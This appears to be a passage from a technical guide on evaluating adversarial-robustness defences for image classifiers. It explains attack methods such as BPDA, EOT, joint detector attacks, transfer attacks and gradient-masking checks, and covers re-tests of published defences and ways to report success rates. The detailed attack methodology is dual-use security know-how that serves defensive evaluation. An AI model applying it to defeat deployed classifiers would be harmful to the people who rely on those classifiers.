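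The four-pixel classifier now has a "defence" that rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.05, and the attacker has a budget of 0.03. Rounding doesn't change the original image, because its pixels are all 0.5, a multiple of 0.05. Without the defence, the image is safe at this budget, since the gap can rise by at most 0.3, to −0.1.

PGD through the defended classifier fails because the defence rounds pixel values. A tiny change to a pixel leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and an attack that starts from the original image never moves. Random starts hardly help, because only about one in 1,900 lands on a successful adversarial image. An evaluator who ran only this attack would report that the defence works perfectly.

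But an attacker can raise a and c to 0.53 and lower b and d to 0.47. Rounding then moves these values to 0.55 and 0.45, and the gap becomes +0.1. Rounding helps the attacker in the same way for any change above 0.025. The defence has therefore reduced the smallest successful change from just over 0.04 to just over 0.025, which makes the classifier weaker even though it appeared invulnerable.

Thermometer encoding, a published defence, replaces each pixel value with a row of yes-or-no answers about whether the value exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reaches without the encoding. They blamed the training, which had used an attack too weak to prepare the network for stronger ones.

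### Approximating a missing gradient

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack defences whose gradients are useless. A gradient computation has a forward pass, which turns the image into scores, and a backward pass, which calculates how each pixel affects those scores. BPDA keeps the real defence in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it replaces the step that has the useless gradient with a smooth substitute.

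Rounding returns an image nearly identical to its input, so the simplest substitute is the identity, which treats rounding as if it changed nothing. For the four-pixel classifier, BPDA gives the gradient (3, −2, 1, −4), which has the right signs. With steps of 0.01 from the original image, the gap stays at −0.4 for two steps and jumps to +0.1 on the third, so an attacker who gave up after two steps without progress would have missed the jump.

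The substitute belongs only in the backward pass. If the attacker also uses it in the forward pass, the calculation leaves out the rounding, the gap appears to stop at −0.1, and the attack seems to have failed. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the step in both passes was either useless or many times less effective than replacing it only in the backward pass.

Identity BPDA was enough to defeat two real defences, JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, which rounds pixel values more coarsely than image files already do. Both belonged to a set of image transformations for which the developers had reported over 60% accuracy at best. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% for the strongest defence in the set and made the classifier predict randomly chosen target classes on 100% of images.

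Sometimes the identity is too crude an approximation, and an attacker can train a substitute instead. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked defences that compress and restore an image before classification. They trained a neural network to imitate each compression method and used its gradients. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet under untargeted attacks at 8/255. Hyperprior and CRDR are neural compression models, and this version of CRDR is designed to produce especially realistic output.

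| Gradient used by the attack | JPEG | Hyperprior | CRDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.30% | 78.73% | 61.72% |
| Classifier only, ignoring the defence | 60.76% | 27.16% | 57.36% |
| Through the defence | 5.19% | 78.72% | 23.92% |
| Identity BPDA | 10.01% | 3.18% | 50.77% |
| Learned BPDA | 0.24% | 0.02% | 26.64% |

Hyperprior shows the same problem as the four-pixel example, but on a real classifier. Attacks that use its exact gradient almost always fail, while attacks that use the learned substitute succeed on almost every image. For CRDR, the exact gradient works better than either substitute, so BPDA isn't automatically the stronger attack. An evaluator would have badly overestimated Hyperprior's robustness by using only the exact gradient, and CRDR's by using only identity BPDA.

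Räber and colleagues argue that realistic reconstructions are truly harder to attack, but their longer runs support a much weaker claim. The table reports attacks of only ten steps. With 400 steps on 5,000 images, accuracy at 8/255 fell to 6.46% for this CRDR model and 1.52% for its less realistic version.

### Averaging over randomness

A randomised defence gives a different gradient on every run. Suppose the four-pixel defence resets one randomly chosen pixel to 0.5 on each run instead of rounding. The attacker has a budget of 0.07.

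If the attacker computes the gradient from a single run in which d was reset, d appears to have no effect, and the attack changes only a, b and c. Because the attack is fitted to that one random draw, the resulting image gets the target class whenever the defence resets d, with a gap of +0.02, but fails on the other three possible runs.

The usual repair is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many runs:

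∇ average of f_r(x) ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇f_{rᵢ}(x)

Here each rᵢ is a fresh draw of the defence's randomness. In the example, all four pixels now have a gradient, the attack changes each of them by 0.07, and the classifier outputs the target class on every run. At a budget of 0.06, the same attack would produce the target class on three runs out of four. Whether that counts as a success depends on the rule the evaluators chose beforehand.

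One early defence randomly resized each image and added a random border. Its developers attacked it using a small, fixed set of sizes and borders, measured 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran that broader attack using expectation over transformation (EOT). Accuracy fell to 0.0% and the targeted success rate reached 100%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked in all ten of ten trials.

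Averaging doesn't help when the gradient is zero on every run, so attacking a defence that both rounds and randomises requires both BPDA and EOT. This takes a lot of compute. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) attacks diffusion purifiers with 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per step, or 4,000 forward and 4,000 backward passes through the purifier per image.

### Attacking a detector and a classifier together

When a classifier has a detector, a targeted attack must produce an image that passes the detector and gets the target class. Suppose the four-pixel classifier, now without rounding or randomness, rejects any image in which a and d differ by 0.09 or more. The best ordinary attack at a budget of 0.05 sets a to 0.55 and d to 0.45, so the detector rejects the image. Within the same budget, the attack can instead set a to 0.53, b to 0.45, c to 0.55 and d to 0.45. The difference between a and d is then 0.08,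 so the image passes the detector, and the gap is +0.04, so it gets the target class.

To find it, the attacker can minimise a joint loss such as

max(−gap, 0) + λ · max(|a − d| − 0.09, 0)

where λ sets the weight of the detector. Each part stops at zero once its condition is met, so the attack can't keep lowering the total by satisfying the detector ever more thoroughly while never reaching the target. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack, and found that many evaluations had used losses without this property.

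They also describe a method that avoids balancing two terms. The attacker picks an ordinary photograph from another class (the target class, in a targeted attack) and changes the original image until an inner layer of the network responds to both images the same way. A detector that relies on those responses then finds little unusual.

Some detectors can be beaten without a joint attack. Athalye and colleagues found that one detector, which measures how far an image lies from its neighbours, missed high-confidence adversarial images made by an attacker who didn't know the detector existed. Its developers had not intended it as a defence.

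### Removing a component and transferring the result

If a component has no usable gradient and no good substitute, the attacker can remove it, attack what remains, and test the resulting image on the complete defended classifier. This often works because adversarial images tend to transfer from one network to another. Carlini and colleagues recommend using a stand-in as similar as possible to the defended model, and images that the stand-in misclassifies with high confidence. Carlini and Wagner used a larger κ to produce such images, which transferred from an ordinary network to one protected by defensive distillation.

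The attack needs extra confidence when the four-pixel defence rounds more coarsely, to the nearest 0.1. An attack on the undefended classifier that stops as soon as it succeeds moves each pixel by about 0.041. Rounding returns all four pixels to 0.5, so the defence seems to have cleaned the image. If the attacker continues until the gap is +0.11, each pixel has moved by 0.051, rounding carries it to 0.6 or 0.4, and the gap after the defence is +0.6. The coarser rounding does help a little, because it raises the smallest successful change from just over 0.04 to just over 0.05, but a test with the first attack would have made it look far more effective.

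Tramèr and colleagues found that complex defences often depend on one or two components, and that attacks aimed at these can be simpler and stronger. They studied thirteen published defences, almost all of which had been tested against some kind of adaptive attack, and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the reported figure.

A transfer attack is worth trying alongside attacks on the whole defended classifier, but it's a poor substitute for them. In Räber and colleagues' tests, a classifier defended with JPEG compression kept 60.76% accuracy when the attack didn't account for the compression, but only 0.24% under the best attack that did.

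*Trans-defense* (Pramanick, Bansal et al., 2025) appears to report only the weaker test, in which the attack targets the classifier alone. Its defence combines a denoiser, a neural network that cleans the image before classification, with a classifier retrained on cleaned images. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, PGD with a budget of 0.2 cut an undefended classifier's accuracy to 9.67%, and the defence raised it to 98.37%. The paper says the denoiser's inputs come from an "attacked dataset", which suggests that the classifier was attacked first and the denoiser applied afterwards. It never mentions taking gradients through the denoiser, and it gives neither the number of PGD steps nor the step size. The 98.37% is therefore good evidence that the denoiser removes perturbations made without regard to it, but there is almost no evidence of how the defence would perform against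 an attacker who knows about the denoiser.

The attack also looks weak on CIFAR-10. Pramanick and colleagues report 64.81% accuracy under PGD for a network with adversarial training, at a budget of 0.05, or nearly 13/255. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% for theirs at 8/255. The networks differ, but a larger budget should normally lower accuracy. The three other attacks in the paper add little evidence, because they all follow the sign of the same gradient as PGD. The denoiser is differentiable, so PGD could run through it without BPDA, and a proper test would be simple to set up.

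### Diffusion purifiers re-tested

Diffusion purifiers are differentiable too, but computing the exact gradient was impractical for a long time. DiffPure runs an image through dozens of denoising steps, each of which uses a large neural network, and an ordinary backward pass has to keep the intermediate results of every step in memory at once. DiffPure's developers approximated the gradient and used that approximation to get the 70.64% they reported.

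Gradient checkpointing solves the memory problem by storing only the image after each denoising step and recalculating the rest during the backward pass. *ADBM* (2024) combined it with PGD and EOT and obtained one of the later estimates of about 46%. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, found that checkpointing keeps memory use constant however many steps the purifier takes, but roughly doubles the running time.

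To test how much the exact gradient matters, Du and colleagues also attacked three purifiers on the same 510 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, once with BPDA and once with the exact gradient. Both attacks used 20 random draws per step, and they scored each finished image over 50 purification runs. The second purifier in the table is a diffusion model with separate rather than continuous noise levels, and the third removes perturbations with an energy-based model, a different kind of image generator.

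| Purifier | BPDA | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Discrete diffusion | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based model | 49.80% | 6.08% |

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why BPDA does badly here. JPEG and simple blurring barely change an image, so the identity is a fair substitute for them, but a diffusion purifier makes large structured changes even to clean images. For the energy-based model, Du and colleagues emphasise a fall from 54.90% to 6.08%. The fall from 49.80% in the table is the fairer comparison, because the 54.90% comes from the original evaluation of a slightly different model.

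Checkpointing is easy to get wrong. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found errors in all the earlier implementations it examined. In some, rounding caused the backward pass to use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. With these errors fixed, it measured 48.05% for DiffPure when each attacked image went through the purifier once, compared with 62.11% in an earlier study. The careful estimates for a single attempt are thus in the forties.

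The most striking re-test by Kassis and colleagues was of MimicDiffusion, which had reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. This purifier builds a new image from pure noise and uses the attacked image only as guidance. The guidance is a gradient, so the attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, which standard software doesn't compute by default. The original evaluation had therefore attacked without any meaningful gradient. Kassis and colleagues supplied the correct one and purified each attacked image 128 times. Only 2.73% of images got their true class on every run, and 25.78% got it by majority vote. Accuracy fell sharply even under majority vote, where a few stray errors don't count against an image, so stricter counting probably explains little of the fall. The attacks were untargeted, so the result doesn't show how often an attacker could get a chosen label.

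Researchers still disagree about how much of a purifier's remaining robustness comes from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) introduced the fixed-randomness test behind the 16.8% figure for DiffPure, and concluded that these purifiers mostly evade the attack through randomness and do little to remove the perturbation. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) warn that in practice an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly until one run produces an error. When Kassis and colleagues allowed for ten runs, DiffPure withstood the attack on 17.19% of images if a single error counted as a break, and on 39.45% by majority vote.

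Wang and colleagues also argue that EOT misleads the attacker because it averages gradients from runs that need different perturbations. Their attack concentrates on the vulnerable runs instead. Kassis and colleagues repeated the comparison with corrected gradients and majority voting. Against DiffPure, Wang's attack left 38.28% accuracy and plain EOT left 39.45%, a difference of three images out of 256. Against another purifier, plain EOT was clearly better, leaving 16.8% accuracy while Wang's attack left 25.39%. On this evidence, attackers gain more from computing the gradient correctly than from replacing EOT's average.

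## Checking whether a failed attack failed for its own reasons

Some attacks fail even though adversarial images exist within the budget. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable mistake in applying them. Several tests can expose such mistakes, and most need only the attack and the defended classifier.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial images. Athalye and colleagues found it in seven of the nine defences they examined. It can come from rounding and randomness, which BPDA and EOT deal with, or from a long chain of computations that shrinks the gradient to almost nothing or makes it explode. It can also arise by accident, when a network learns gradients that point the wrong way during training.

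Defensive distillation was an early case. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained one network, then trained a second of the same size to reproduce the first one's probabilities. They divided the logits by a constant called the temperature, for instance 100, during training but not afterwards. They reported that the gradients attackers rely on became smaller by a factor of 10^30.

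The second network compensates for the division by learning logits about 100 times larger. For the earlier cat picture, logits of 5, 3 and 1 would become 500, 300 and 100. Softmax then gives "dog" a probability of about 10 to the power −87, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero, so an attack that works from the probabilities has no gradient to follow. Dividing the logits by 100 again restores the original probabilities, and the attacker can then find adversarial images. These images also fool the network without the division, because dividing the logits never changes which class has the largest one.

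Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, shrank the softmax inputs by this division, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and reached the target class on 96.4% of handwritten digits. The fast gradient sign method still failed after the same division, and they could not explain why. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a new variant.

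The same fault can appear in a network with no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes two-class networks, trained on voting data, whose output probabilities were often exactly 1 and 0. The gradients were zero in those cases too, and a modified loss based on differences between logits solved the problem.

### More steps and a larger budget

The simplest test is to double the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds on more images, it had not finished, and the evaluator should keep doubling until the success rate levels off. Carlini and colleagues say white-box attacks at 8/255 generally need under 100 or 1,000 steps, although attacking one defence took a million. An attack with many steps should also succeed more often than a one-step attack. If it doesn't, it has probably become stuck.

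An attack's success rate can stop changing as steps are added and still be wrong. When the four-pixel defence rounds to the nearest 0.05, PGD started from the original image never changes the image, so its success rate is equally low at 100 and 200 steps and it passes the doubling test.

Enlarging the budget exposes this fault, because the attack makes no progress at any budget. With no limit on the perturbation, a targeted attacker could replace the picture with a photograph of the target class, so the targeted success rate should reach 100%. An untargeted attack should cut accuracy to chance by a budget of 0.5, where every image can become the same grey square. If the results stop short of these limits, the attack is at fault. The success rate should also never fall as the budget grows, which is what *Busting the Paper Ballot* observed on one of its networks.

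Even respected defences can fail the unlimited-budget test. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) attacked ten images on each of six published robust classifiers, with no limit on the perturbation. The attack failed on at least two of the ten images for every classifier. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. The failures show that the attack can get stuck on these classifiers, but not how many more images a better attack would break at 8/255.

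### Searching without the gradient

Random search doesn't use the gradient, so gradient masking doesn't affect it. It is also a very poor way to find adversarial images, so if it finds any that the main attack missed, the main attack needs fixing. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image. On the four-pixel classifier with rounding and a budget of 0.03, about one random perturbation in 1,900 produces the target class, so 10,000 tries would find about five adversarial images where PGD started from the original image found none.

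Some gradient-free attacks estimate the gradient from the classifier's confidence scores on many slightly different images, and others use only the predicted label. They have less information than a white-box attack, so they should do worse, on individual images as well as on average. Carlini and colleagues treat a gradient-free attack that does better as strong evidence of gradient masking. They add that randomised defences often defeat gradient-free attacks too, so the failure of such an attack is weak evidence that a randomised defence is robust.

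If a gradient-free attack lowers accuracy more than a gradient-based one, the gradient-based result is suspect, and the true robustness may be far lower than either result. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested logit squeezing, a training method that penalises large logits, on MNIST. Accuracy was 70.6% under PGD with its usual settings and 54.1% under SPSA, a gradient-free attack. It fell to 39.0% when PGD used more and larger steps, and to 5.0% when that stronger PGD attack was repeated from 10,000 random starting points.

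A related check replaces the gradient with random noise. The compression defence Hyperprior had appeared almost invulnerable to attacks using its exact gradient. When Räber and colleagues replaced that gradient with noise, the attack did about as well as before, so the exact gradient had been no more useful to the attack than noise.

Some developers now report several of these checks together. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) varies the number of steps from 1 to 200 and compares four standard attacks. The model's accuracy is highest under Square Attack, the gradient-free one, as expected when gradients are not masked. This makes masking less likely, but an attack designed for the defence could still do better than all four.

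### Taking the defence apart

If a defence is randomised, the evaluator can draw one set of random values and reuse it on every run. If the attack still fails, randomness isn't the explanation, and Carlini and colleagues say the attack is probably not working correctly. Once the attack succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and watch the success rate fall.

The next step is to remove the defence and attack the remaining network. An ordinary network should lose nearly all its accuracy. If it doesn't, either the attack is faulty or a component not intended as a defence is interfering with the attack. Removing components one at a time shows which one is responsible.

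Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used both methods. This defence makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes predictions from many layers of the network, and combines them with an unusual voting rule. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the rule with a plain average, they found adversarial images much more easily. Many of those images also fooled the complete defence, so the voting rule had only made them harder to find.

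A defence can pass this test and still be masking gradients. With distillation, for example, raising the temperature weakened the older attacks but did not strengthen the defence. On handwritten digits, the older attacks' success rate fell from 91% at a temperature of 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. With Carlini and Wagner's improved attack, the temperature had no visible effect on the size of the perturbation the attacker needed (a correlation of −0.05).

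### Plotting the loss around an image

To see what the attack is up against, an evaluator can plot the loss near a single image. This takes two directions d₁ and d₂, one of them usually following the gradient or leading to a known adversarial image, and the other random. The evaluator then computes the loss at

x + α·d₁ + β·d₂

for a grid of values of α and β, and draws the result as a surface. On a smooth slope, small steps lead somewhere useful. On a surface full of spikes and pits, the gradient at one point says little about the next.

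For the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence, Zhang and colleagues found extremely sharp spikes in the loss surface. With the randomness fixed, the surface became smooth, apart from one large dip where an attack could still get stuck. Averaging over many random draws removed most of the spikes. The plots therefore suggest that the randomness was a cause and that EOT was part of the remedy. A smooth plot is weaker evidence than a spiky one, because it covers only two of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image and could miss spikes in the others.

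A numerical version of this check compares the computed gradient with the actual change in the loss after a tiny step. *DRIFT* (2025) measured this along ten random directions per image for an ImageNet defence and reported a mismatch of 0.001 to 0.01, with a median gradient length of 1.67. The paper concludes that the gradients are informative and unmasked.

That conclusion is too strong, because a gradient can be correct at every point and still lead the attack into a nearby local minimum. The test used steps of at most 0.01 in l2 distance, while a perturbation of 8/255 can reach an l2 distance of 12.2 on a 224-by-224 photograph. Evaluators should also report the error as a share of the slope. Along a random direction in such a photograph, a gradient of length 1.67 gives a typical slope of only about 0.004, so an absolute error of 0.001 to 0.01 would be about as large as the slope itself.

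### Automatic warnings

Pintor and colleagues turned several of these tests into automatic indicators. One triggers if the gradient is zero or the software can't compute it. Another triggers if the loss changes by an average of 10% or more at 100 random points extremely close to the image. To check whether an attack had finished, they measured how much of its total progress came in the last ten steps, and treated 1% or more as a warning.

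They also found a bug in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries of the time. PGD may reach the target class at step 40 and leave it by step 100, but the libraries returned the last image even when only an earlier one had succeeded. The fix is to keep the best image found at any step.

They applied the indicators to defences whose original evaluations were known to be wrong, then repaired the attacks. The table gives the accuracy under attack for six of these defences, each tested on 100 images.

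| Defence | Main fault in the attack | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradient rounded to zero | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Erratic loss, successful images discarded | 67% | 9% |
| Random transformations | Erratic loss, successful images discarded | 32% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | Only 10 steps | 48% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 1% |
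| Deep neural rejection | Attack unfinished or stuck in the "reject" class | 75% | 3% |

The k-winners-take-all network keeps only its most active neurons and switches off the rest. As a control, Pintor and colleagues ran the indicators on an adversarially trained network, which kept 48% accuracy and triggered no warnings. The indicators detect only known faults, so an evaluation without warnings may still be wrong.

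### The binarization test

All these tests look for signs of trouble. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, took a more direct approach: they changed the classifier so that an adversarial image definitely existed, and checked whether the attack could find it. Their binarization test works as follows for one image:

1. Draw random perturbed copies of the image from well inside the budget, and at least one from its outer edge.
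2. Run all the copies through the defended network, up to its last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one that has only two classes, and train it to put the original image and the inner copies in one class and the edge copies in the other.
4. Check that the new layer separates the two groups perfectly. If it can't, skip the image.
5. Run the original attack, starting from the original image.

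Any edge copy is now an adversarial image within the budget, so an attack that finds nothing is too weak. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. The rest of the network stays the same, so whatever hindered the attack on the real classifier will probably hinder it in the test too.

The test can be too easy if the new layer assigns a large region to the second class, because even random guessing will then find that region. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also run a random attack that gets about as many tries as the real one. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the real attack almost always succeeds. If the random attack then does nearly as well, the real attack's success is weak evidence that it is strong.

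Defences with detectors need two tests. In the regular test, the planted image must get past the detector. But a detector built for the original task may rarely react to images in the new task, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. In the inverted test, the attack must find an image that the detector rejects, which is difficult for an attack that ignores the detector.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences with weak original evaluations, and eleven of those evaluations failed. Nobody had previously broken two of these eleven defences. For one of them, the original attack found the planted image only 4% of the time because a mistake in the code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing the mistake and running the attack for 75 steps instead of 20 raised this to 100% and cut the defence's accuracy from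 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence used a detector, which the original attack did not take into account. A new attack on both the classifier and the detector cut the reported robustness from 99% to below 12%.

The two faulty evaluations that passed show what the test can't detect. In one, the attack pushed images away from the network's predicted label even when that label was wrong, so it occasionally corrected the network's mistakes. The binarized classifier makes no mistakes on clean images, so this bug had no effect in the test. In the other, the test was so easy that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

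The binarization test has only two classes, so it also doesn't check whether a targeted attack can reach its target class without landing in a third. An attack could pass the test and still do badly on ImageNet, where it can land in any of 998 other wrong classes.

A successful attack counts even if it fails the test. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences scored below 0.95. Their adversarial images are still valid, though a stronger attack might find more.

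Zhang and colleagues ran the test on a newer defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere. The developers' original attack found the planted image only 60% of the time. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses a related approach borrowed from privacy research, introducing its probes during training. It reports weaknesses that standard evaluations had missed in both certified and empirical defences.

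### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing shows how much a defense's measured accuracy can depend on the number of attack steps. In 2018, Kannan and colleagues reported that it kept 27.9% accuracy under targeted attacks at 16/255. This looked like a very large advance, because their own version of adversarial training kept only 3.9%.

Their attacks took at most ten steps of up to 2/255 each, so a pixel value could move at most 20/255. PGD starts from a random point, and a value that starts at one edge of the budget has to move 32/255 to reach the other edge. For some pixels, ten steps were too few even if every step went in the right direction.

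Engstrom and colleagues began with the evaluation code and trained network that Kannan and colleagues had released. The code ran attacks for 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 cut accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, or until it stopped improving. With random targets, the network assigned the target class to 98.6% of images, the true class to 0.6%, and another class to the remaining 0.8% or so. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

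Plots of the loss surface suggest why short attacks had failed against the network defended with logit pairing. Around some images, its loss surface was bumpier than an ordinary network's, with a dip close to the original image. When the targeted attack was traced on a single image, it needed more steps than on an undefended network but still reached the target.

In a private reply, Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released network but said their published figures came from different models, which they had not released. The 0.6% result therefore shows that the released network was not robust and casts serious doubt on the 27.9%, but nobody outside the original team could test the 27.9% directly. Carlini and colleagues later urged developers to release the exact model they had evaluated.

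Mosbach and colleagues also objected that the released network used in the re-test had learned its labels from clean images only and used attacked images just for the pairing, while Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended training on a mixture of both. They therefore trained several versions on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and tested another network that Kannan and colleagues had released. All the attacks in the table had random targets and a budget of 16/255. The last three columns show the share of 1,000 images that the network classified correctly.

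| Training | Clean accuracy | 10 steps, 1 start | 400 steps, 1 start | 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released network, with pairing | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Half attacked images | 46.3% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Half attacked images, with pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| Only attacked images | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Only attacked images, with pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

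The ten-step attack ranked the networks incorrectly. The released network looked the most robust of the five under that attack but was by far the least robust under the strongest one. An evaluator who knew that ten steps gave inflated figures, but still used them to compare defences, would have chosen the least robust network.

Pairing may still give some protection. It raised accuracy under attack by 4.1 points for the network trained with half its images attacked. For the network trained entirely on attacked images, it raised that accuracy by only 0.2 points, or two images, and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether even the remaining gain was real, because pairing also distorts the loss surface and a still stronger attack might remove the gain.

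### When the attack breaks the rules

A bug can also make an attack look stronger than it is. In 2024, the first version of Zhang and colleagues' re-test reported that their attack had reduced the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence to almost zero accuracy at 8/255. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's two developers, tried to reproduce this with his own code, which tracked the perturbation size, and got inconsistent results. He then read the original code and found that the perturbations were far too large.

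The attack ran in up to 20 rounds. Each round limited its changes to 8/255, but measured them from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, repeated the procedure and measured a largest change of 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four. The total change could reach 160/255 after 20 rounds. By the sixteenth round, it could already exceed half the pixel range, which is enough to erase any image.

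The authors acknowledged the mistake within days and published a corrected version in 2025. In that version, a properly limited attack still broke most of the defence's claimed robustness. The original conclusion that the defence was weak was therefore largely right, but the near-zero figure was not evidence for it.

The usual tests would not have caught this bug. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying any new attack on defences already known to be broken, which is a good way to detect attacks that are too weak. But an attack that exceeds its budget would pass this test easily. It would also do well in the binarization test and reach 100% success as the budget grows.

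Zhang and colleagues addressed this by separating the attack from the measurement. The attack script saves its final images to disk, and a second, independent script loads them and tests them on the original defence. The second script should load the clean images directly from the dataset, so that any error in the attack's starting images doesn't carry over. It can then check the size of each perturbation, the pixel values and the label. Publishing the saved images would let other teams repeat the measurement without running the attack.

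## Success rates, robust accuracy and distortion curves

Once an attack has passed these checks, the evaluator has a set of attacked images and the label the defended classifier gave each one. The same labels can produce very different percentages, depending on which outcomes the evaluator counts as failures and which images they include in the denominator.

### One attack, several percentages

Suppose a defended classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly without any attack. The evaluator attacks each of the 900 once, with a random target class. Afterwards, the classifier still labels 750 correctly, assigns the target class to 60 and assigns some other class to 90.

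In the formulas below, N is the number of test images (1,000), M is the number that the classifier labels correctly before the attack (900), x′ is the attacked version of an image x, and # is the number of images that meet a condition.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | #{C(x) = y} / N | 90.0% |
| Accuracy under targeted attack | #{C(x) = y and C(x′) = y} / N | 75.0% |
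| Targeted success rate | #{C(x) = y and C(x′) = t} / M | 6.7% |
| Mislabelling rate | #{C(x) = y and C(x′) ≠ y} / M | 16.7% |

The developers could truthfully report that the defence stopped 93.3% of targeted attacks (840 of 900), that it kept 75% accuracy, or that the attack caused 16.7% of the attacked images to be mislabelled. The first figure sounds best because it counts as successes the 90 images labelled as neither the true class nor the target, and leaves out the 100 images that were misclassified before the attack. It supports only the weaker claim that the attacker usually can't choose the label.

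Counting every failed attack as "stopped" also credits the defence with attacks that would have failed anyway. When Xu and colleagues targeted "road", about 85% of their attacks failed on undefended ResNets. Evaluators should therefore run the same attack, with the same targets, on the undefended classifier and report both results.

Papers use different denominators for success rates. Dong and colleagues divide untargeted successes by M but targeted successes by N, and they attack every image, including those the classifier already gets wrong. Under their definition, the targeted success rate in the example would be between 6.0% and 16.0%, depending on how many of the 100 images that the evaluator skipped also reached the target. Papers also use different names for the same rate. *SAIPAS* (2025), which attacks classifiers of radar images, lists "fooling rate", "attack success rate" and "error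 rate" as names for the mislabelling rate. It averages this rate over classes, so a class with few images counts as much as one with many.

Dividing by M also makes classifiers hard to compare, because each one has its own set of initially correct images, as *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) points out. Suppose an attack cuts one classifier's accuracy from 95% to 60% and another's from 70% to 55%. The mislabelling rates are 36.8% and 21.4%, so the second classifier looks more robust, even though the first is right more often with and without the attack. Reporting clean accuracy and accuracy under attack next to any success rate avoids this confusion.

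### Combining attacks image by image

The evaluator now runs a second attack on the same 900 images with the same targets. This attack also reaches the target on 60 images, 20 of which the first attack had already broken. Each attack has a targeted success rate of 6.7%, but together they break 100 different images, or 11.1%. The 11.1% figure is the per-image worst case, which counts an image as broken if any attack in the set breaks it.

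Carlini and colleagues recommend this calculation under the heading "Report the per-example attack success rate". Let s(a, x) be 1 if the classifier withstands attack a on image x, and 0 if it doesn't. They want

mean over x of [ min over a of s(a, x) ]

and not

min over a of [ mean over x of s(a, x) ]

The first formula gives 88.9% in the example and the second gives 93.3%. Carlini and colleagues say that the strongest single attack often comes close to the per-image result, but the evaluator can't know whether it does without calculating the per-image result too. That calculation also prevents the unhelpful conclusion that one defence is better against attack X and another against attack Y.

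"Per-example" here means that the evaluator records an outcome for every image in the test set before computing a rate. A figure with three defended images and their labels doesn't meet the guideline, even if all three labels are correct, because it contains no rate.

Robust accuracy uses the same rule for untargeted attacks:

robust accuracy = #{C(x) = y and C(a(x)) = y for every attack a tried} / N

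A targeted attack that lands in any wrong class also counts against robust accuracy. The 75% in the example is therefore an upper bound. If the second attack also caused 150 images to be mislabelled, the two attacks together would leave between 62% and 75% of the test images correct, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. The average for each attack doesn't show this overlap, so evaluators should publish the outcome for each image under each attack.

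If the second attack had used newly drawn targets, the 11.1% would measure how often an attacker reaches either of two classes, which is easier than reaching one. Repeated runs of a randomised defence cause a similar problem, because an image that is classified as the target on 2% of runs has a 64% chance of being classified that way at least once in 50.

### Trying every wrong class

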